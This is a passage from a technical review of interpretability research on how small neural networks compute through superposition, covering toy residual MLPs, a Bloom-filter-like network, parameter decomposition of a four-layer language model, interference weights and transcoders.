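| neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| first only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The readout computes this combination from class averages. Other active inputs disturb individual neurons, but each class has many neurons, so the disturbances largely cancel. Different coefficients on the same four classes give any other logical function of the two inputs. The network kept this dense design even when it had enough neurons to give every pair its own neuron, which would have been error-free. With ten or more active inputs it began to fail, and its output was sometimes roughly 0.4 times the number of active inputs in the pair.

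Newgas gives two explanations for why training didn't find the sparse codes of the theory. The first is based on the variance of the outputs, which Newgas estimates scales as s²/d for the dense network and as s/√d, divided by a squared logarithm, for the sparse construction, where s is the number of active inputs and d the number of neurons. The dense network should therefore have lower variance in wide layers with few active inputs. This argument is approximate and doesn't really apply at this size, because with 100 inputs and 1,000 neurons, the theoretical recipe would connect each neuron to about two thirds of the inputs, which isn't sparse. The second explanation is more convincing here, since training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and spreading a computation over many small weights keeps that penalty low.

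It is also unclear how much of this circuit had to be learned. When Newgas froze the first layer at random values and trained only the readout, a similar pattern of readout weights appeared. The two-valued weights lower the loss by a constant factor. This is what one would expect from the theorem about random layers, and it makes the network a weaker example of learned computation than the 50-neuron network.

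### A network that works like a Bloom filter

Gibson (2026), in *Neural Networks Learn Bloom Filters*, trained a one-layer network to identify which tokens are present in its input. An input contains a few tokens from a large vocabulary, each with a random positive amount. Whatever the amounts, the network has to assign equal probability to the tokens present and none to the rest. The loss compares the network's probabilities with the correct ones, so slightly raised scores for absent tokens add little to the loss as long as present tokens score much higher.

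Training gave each token a sparse, random-looking set of neurons, much like a codeword. Gibson compares the result to a Bloom filter, a data structure that records each item in a set by marking a few positions in a shared list. The filter accepts an item as part of the set if all its positions are marked. It therefore accepts every item in the set, along with any absent item whose positions other items happen to have marked.

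In Gibson's idealised version of the network, each neuron reads one position of the residual stream and subtracts whatever exceeds a fixed threshold. If the threshold is 0.2 and the position holds 0.9, the neuron writes −0.7 and leaves 0.2. Since

$$v - \mathrm{ReLU}(v - t) = \min(v, t),$$

every marked position ends up at the same level t, however large the amounts were and however many tokens marked it. A token's score is then highest when all its positions are marked. The residual connection is essential to this design, because it supplies the v from which the neuron subtracts.

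The trained weights fit the idea well, with the positive entries of the input weights and the negative entries of the output weights in exactly matching places. The network also makes the same kind of mistake as a Bloom filter. In rare cases, an absent token whose positions are all marked gets about the same probability as the tokens present. But the trained network's probabilities are closer to equal than Gibson's analysis can explain, so the analysis is missing part of the mechanism.

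### Where the three networks agree

| | Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim | Newgas | Gibson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | ReLU of each feature | AND of each pair | which tokens are present |
| Input values | −1 to 1 | 0 or 1 | positive amounts |
| Loss | fourth power | squared error, reweighted | difference between probabilities |
| Neurons that read a feature strongly | 5 to 7 of 50 | all | a sparse subset |
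| Residual connection | no | no | yes |

In all three networks, the input weights fall into two groups of values in a pattern that looks random, and a linear readout computes the outputs from the neurons' activations. In Newgas's network the low value helps compute the output, whereas in the 50-neuron network it mainly keeps neurons off.

Overlaps also have different effects. In the 50-neuron network, they cause errors whenever two features are active together. In Gibson's network, overlap between the tokens present helps, because they then mark fewer positions and leave less room for false matches. The fourth-power loss pushes a network to avoid large errors, whereas Gibson's solution is almost exact on most inputs and clearly wrong on a few. Shi and colleagues rightly warn that such solutions depend on the architecture and the loss. With three tasks, three losses and different numbers of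 neurons, we can't attribute the difference between sparse and dense codes to any single cause.

### What one layer leaves untested

All three networks have a single hidden layer, but only Gibson's is a residual MLP. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim ran no experiment that combines the fourth-power loss with the residual connection, so it isn't known whether the standard model would learn codewords if only its loss changed.

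A single layer also receives clean inputs, so none of these experiments includes the leaked signals that make deeper networks hard in theory, and the 50-neuron network has no biases to suppress them. Linsefors trained networks on noisy inputs and correctly predicted that they would connect each circuit to few neurons. She had expected a compromise that kept the circuits distinguishable, but Linsefors and Phil report that the networks used close to the minimum number of neurons per circuit and did not use superposition. She had trained them with squared error, which gives superposition no advantage to offset the effect of the noise. The compromise might appear if networks were trained with the fourth power of the error instead. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim leave open whether deeper networks would learn anything like the error-correction layers in the proofs.

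## How far do the findings carry over to deeper networks and language models?

The general approach carries over better than the specific results. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* splits the weights of a small language model into parts that mostly have recognisable jobs. Unlike in the toy models, the output weights also appear to split. But the decomposition fails when someone searches for the most damaging way to remove its unimportant parts. Work at Anthropic shows that a large weight between two features of a trained transformer can be meaningless.

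### What the toy models leave out

In the standard models, SPD found an exact split of W_in by feature. Such a split is impossible when the residual stream is crowded, as it probably is in language models.

Language models are unlikely to exploit mixing as the standard model does, because they train their embedding along with everything else and their task isn't to copy each input to the output and add something.

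The toy features are also independent, so parts that are active together almost always belong to the same feature. Real features are often correlated, so the usual rule for grouping subcomponents would tend to merge separate mechanisms that occur in the same texts. Correlation also changes the weights. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, trained a small model on two sets of 100 features that never appeared together. The weights between the sets varied more than those within a set, and some were very large and negative. Presumably nothing keeps such weights small, because they do no harm on the training data.

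The exact sums do not fully carry over to models with normalisation. The language model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* divides the stream by the square root of its average squared entry before passing it to each layer. If the stream is (3, 4), the next layer receives about (0.85, 1.13). If an earlier layer adds (0, 4), the stream becomes (3, 8) and the next layer receives about (0.50, 1.32). The first number drops even though the earlier layer added nothing to it. A layer's effect on the output therefore depends on what all the other layers have added, and the steps after the last W_out are no longer strictly linear. In one case study, removing a single part of the last attention layer essentially destroyed the model's prediction, probably because that part sets the typical size of the activations.

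With attention, a mechanism can start at one token and finish at another. The grouping algorithm that the team used for the language model can't join the two halves because they are active at different positions, and it only compares parts at the same position.

The toy tasks also never require one layer to build on another's result, so finding components that span two or three layers doesn't show that a method can identify computations that do require this.

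### Decomposing a language model

The language model has four layers and 67 million parameters, and the team trained it on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text. Its residual stream has 768 dimensions, and each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons. VPD decomposed the 24 weight matrices inside the layers, which have about 28 million parameters in total, but not the embedding and unembedding matrices.

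It had 38,912 subcomponents available and used about 10,000 of them, with an average of 205 active at each token position. In further runs with half to four times as many available, a slightly different count put the number in use at a steady 6,500 to 7,000 or so. SPD likewise left most of its spare subcomponents unused in the deeper toy models.

The most important change from SPD is that VPD uses gradient ascent to find damaging masks, and trains the subcomponents to withstand both these and random masks.

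The team wanted explanations of single inputs to combine into explanations of the whole model. Suppose one set of parts explains the model's output on one text and a second set explains its output on another. If the parts outside each set can be included or omitted in any combination without changing the output on that set's text, the two sets together will work on both texts, and more explanations can be merged the same way. But two parts may have no effect only because they cancel each other. A merged explanation could then include only one of them and give the wrong output.

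The second change is the penalty on frequently used parts. During development, some subcomponents seemed to do two unrelated jobs, one when their reading was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative. If importances are either 0 or 1 and subcomponent c is important at n_c positions, the new penalty is proportional to

$$\sum_c n_c \log_2(1+n_c).$$

The penalty is about 507 for one subcomponent that is important at 80 positions, and about 277 in total for eight subcomponents that are important at ten positions each. SPD's penalty would be 80 in both cases.

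VPD also replaces SPD's tiny prediction networks with a single eight-layer transformer that takes as input the activations from every layer and position. Based on its listed dimensions, this transformer has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the language model. Its size could become a problem when VPD is applied to larger models.

| Version of the model | Loss on held-out text | Share of original training needed to reach that loss |
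|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Together, the subcomponents thus contain nearly everything the model needs, but the ones that VPD marks as important are not enough on their own. Keeping only those gives a higher loss than using random masks, which on average leave half of every fully unimportant subcomponent in place. The supposedly unimportant subcomponents must therefore contribute something collectively.

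The team also compared VPD with transcoders, which replace an MLP layer with a wider, sparsely active layer trained to reproduce its outputs. With each method's usual training objective, VPD reproduced the model better than transcoders did for a given number of active parts. This advantage disappeared when the team matched the objectives. To test interpretability, the team showed a language model several texts that activated a part and one that didn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. The language model did about as well with VPD's parts as with those of ordinarily trained transcoders, as long as the team ignored importances below 0.1.

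### How far does the decomposition withstand adversarial masks?

The team used the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical, to measure how far the masked model's predictions moved from the original's. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for damaging masks, 3.8 after 80 steps and 40 after 320. A long enough search can therefore severely distort the model's output by removing only parts that VPD marks as unimportant.

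Shi and colleagues conclude in their survey of superposition that the decomposition only partly meets the requirement to survive any combination of ablations. This matters because the requirement distinguishes parameter decomposition from methods that only find a small set of parts that produce the right output.

Complete robustness may be too much to ask, so the team suggests that a decomposition should only have to withstand the ablations people are likely to perform when they study or edit a model. But in the table, even the obvious ablation, removing everything unimportant at once, noticeably increases the loss.

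One of the case studies shows how weaker tests can mislead. The model reads a text with an unclosed angle bracket and gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. The team built a graph of the parts involved and then removed the outputs of the second attention layer from it:

- In the original model, removing the same parts lowered the probability to 0.015.
- In the graph with adversarial masks on the remaining parts, the probability fell to 0.021.
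- In the graph with the importances themselves as masks, it stayed at about 1.

The last version would have led a researcher to conclude that the second attention layer doesn't matter. Selecting parts with this simpler kind of mask also produced a much smaller graph of 14 parts, which predicted the closing bracket correctly but failed completely under adversarial masks.

### Do input and output weights still split differently?

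If the language model's MLP output matrices stayed undivided, as W_out does in the toy models, each could need up to 768 active subcomponents at every position. But the whole model uses only 205, and no single layer uses more than 92 on average, so the output matrices can't be undivided blocks with close to full rank.

Some of their parts are also quite specialised. Six subcomponents of the third layer's MLP output matrix are active mainly on the first character of emoticons. The team changed the write direction of one of them to point towards the letter "o", and the model began to predict surprised faces. (They chose this example because it looked easy, and conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples worked better.)

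In the second layer, the attention value matrix, which reads from the residual stream, has 226 subcomponents in use, and the output matrix, which writes back to the stream, has 97. Subtracting the subcomponents across all the attention matrices from the layer's total of 848 leaves 462 for the two MLP matrices together, well below the layer's 3,072 neurons.

That suggests this language model may differ from the toy models because its MLP layer performs fewer separate computations than it has neurons. In that case, the layer's activation patterns can be linearly independent and W_out can split. An undivided W_out may then be typical only of layers with far fewer neurons than computations.

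Alternatively, VPD may accept too much error, as SPD did in the toy models when its importance penalty was too high. SPD allowed masks to fall below zero, and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reports that the spurious splitting in those runs largely disappears when they can't. The resemblance between those runs and APD's results was therefore partly an artefact. VPD doesn't allow negative masks, but its errors under adversarial masks are so large that we can't be sure the output weights split as cleanly as the counts suggest.

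### Can researchers read the weights directly?

Multiplying out the weights, as researchers do in residual MLPs, is less reliable when features are in superposition. Features that share directions also share weights, so the product for two features includes contributions that belong to other pairs. Olah and colleagues call the resulting unwanted connections interference weights.

Olah and colleagues demonstrated interference weights in the 2022 model of superposition, which is trained to return each feature unchanged. WᵀW would therefore ideally be the identity matrix, and the off-diagonal entries of the trained model's WᵀW are mostly interference. When they trained two such models from different random seeds, the intended weights were clearly positive in both, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In this simple case the intended weights are also larger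 than the interference weights.

In a second model, which compressed a more complicated set of connections between 128 features into 16 dimensions, the two kinds of weight overlapped in size, so no size threshold could separate them. The researchers describe the work as preliminary and ask readers to treat its claims with low confidence.

In the standard residual MLP, the overlaps that cause the mixing are unwanted connections of the same kind, yet the trained network performs worse without them. A connection that looks like noise when examined alone can be useful to the rest of the network.

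Olah and colleagues also question whether mechanisms add up in the weights, as every parameter decomposition assumes. Suppose two features share one dimension, one as positive values and the other as negative values, and a circuit has to double each. A single weight of 2 doubles both, but adding a separate weight of 2 for each feature would give 4. One could call the shared weight a single component here, but that is less natural when mechanisms share only part of their weights. SPD's critic raised a similar objection. Shi and colleagues point out that nobody has tested parameter decomposition on a network in which the interference is known in advance, so the disagreement remains open.

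Turner, Wu and Batson (*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026) looked for interference in a one-layer transformer trained on real text and code. The model has 2.9 million parameters and a 256-dimensional residual stream. It has no normalisation or biases, so products of its matrices are exact. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder plus an error term and multiplied out all the connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs. This produced about 331 million weights, more than a hundred times as many as in the original model.

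For example, in the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model correctly predicts "E" after the token "IN". But the largest weight on the direct route from "IN" to the output is for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight can only make predictions worse. This direct route is the same product of embedding and unembedding that causes the mixing in residual MLPs.

To sort the weights, Turner and colleagues measured how much each one changes the output probabilities, which they call its effectiveness:

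$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\big].$$

Here a lists how much the connection adds to each token's score before the scores become probabilities, and the variance counts each token in proportion to its probability p. If a connection adds 2 to the score of a token with a probability of 0.5, its effectiveness is 0.5. If the token's probability is 0.001, the effectiveness is only about 0.002. The connection to "utions" is large but ineffective because other parts of the model have already made that token very unlikely. Another measure, helpfulness, is the average rise in the loss when a connection is removed.

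Large weights were misleading for some features but not others. A feature for Chinese text had its largest weights on the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and these did lower the loss. Another feature, active on line breaks, had its largest direct weights on token positions, but the attention layer wrote nearly the opposite amounts, so position added little more than a constant. In deeper residual MLPs, other layers can likewise offset a neuron's direct contribution.

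Removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Removing all but 1% left roughly as many weights as the original model has, but performance was much worse. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful. In a random sample, about 48% of the weights had a positive average effect, although some of these effects were too small to distinguish from zero.

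So filtering out interference helps with individual features but still leaves tens of millions of weights to interpret. Turner and colleagues suspect that tokens and transcoder features are the wrong units, and that the model would look sparser if described in other units. The parts found by parameter decomposition are one candidate, but they also interact through a shared stream, and Turner and colleagues expect similar interference between them. The model's loss was still falling when training stopped, so longer training might have removed some of the harmful weights. But a one-layer model without normalisation is about the easiest transformer to interpret in this way.

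### Evidence from other architectures and methods

Bilinear layers avoid part of the difficulty because researchers can analyse them from the weights alone. Sharkey notes that, in language models of about 120 million parameters, bilinear layers perform at least as well per parameter as ordinary MLP layers. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) derives the features and interactions of a bilinear MLP-only model directly from its weights, although the features aren't necessarily sparse. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024) applies the approach to handwritten digits and to language models. This is the closest counterpart on real data to the work on toy residual MLPs, but it makes the weights readable by changing the architecture, so it doesn't help with models that already use ReLUs or similar functions.

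Researchers have also tested transcoders on toy models with known mechanisms. In a Transformer Circuits Thread note, they use the absolute-value task to show that a transcoder can use a different mechanism from the layer it replaces.

A related failure can occur when a computation takes several layers. Cross-layer transcoders read the residual stream at one layer and write to that layer and every later one. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a Boolean toy model in which each layer builds on the previous one's result. The transcoders could replace these chains with sums of one-step computations that gave the right outputs but didn't match how the model produced them. According to an online post about the same work, common sparsity penalties can encourage this, and there is preliminary evidence of similar discrepancies in real language models.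 The standard residual MLPs couldn't have revealed this fault, because their tasks require only one-step computations.
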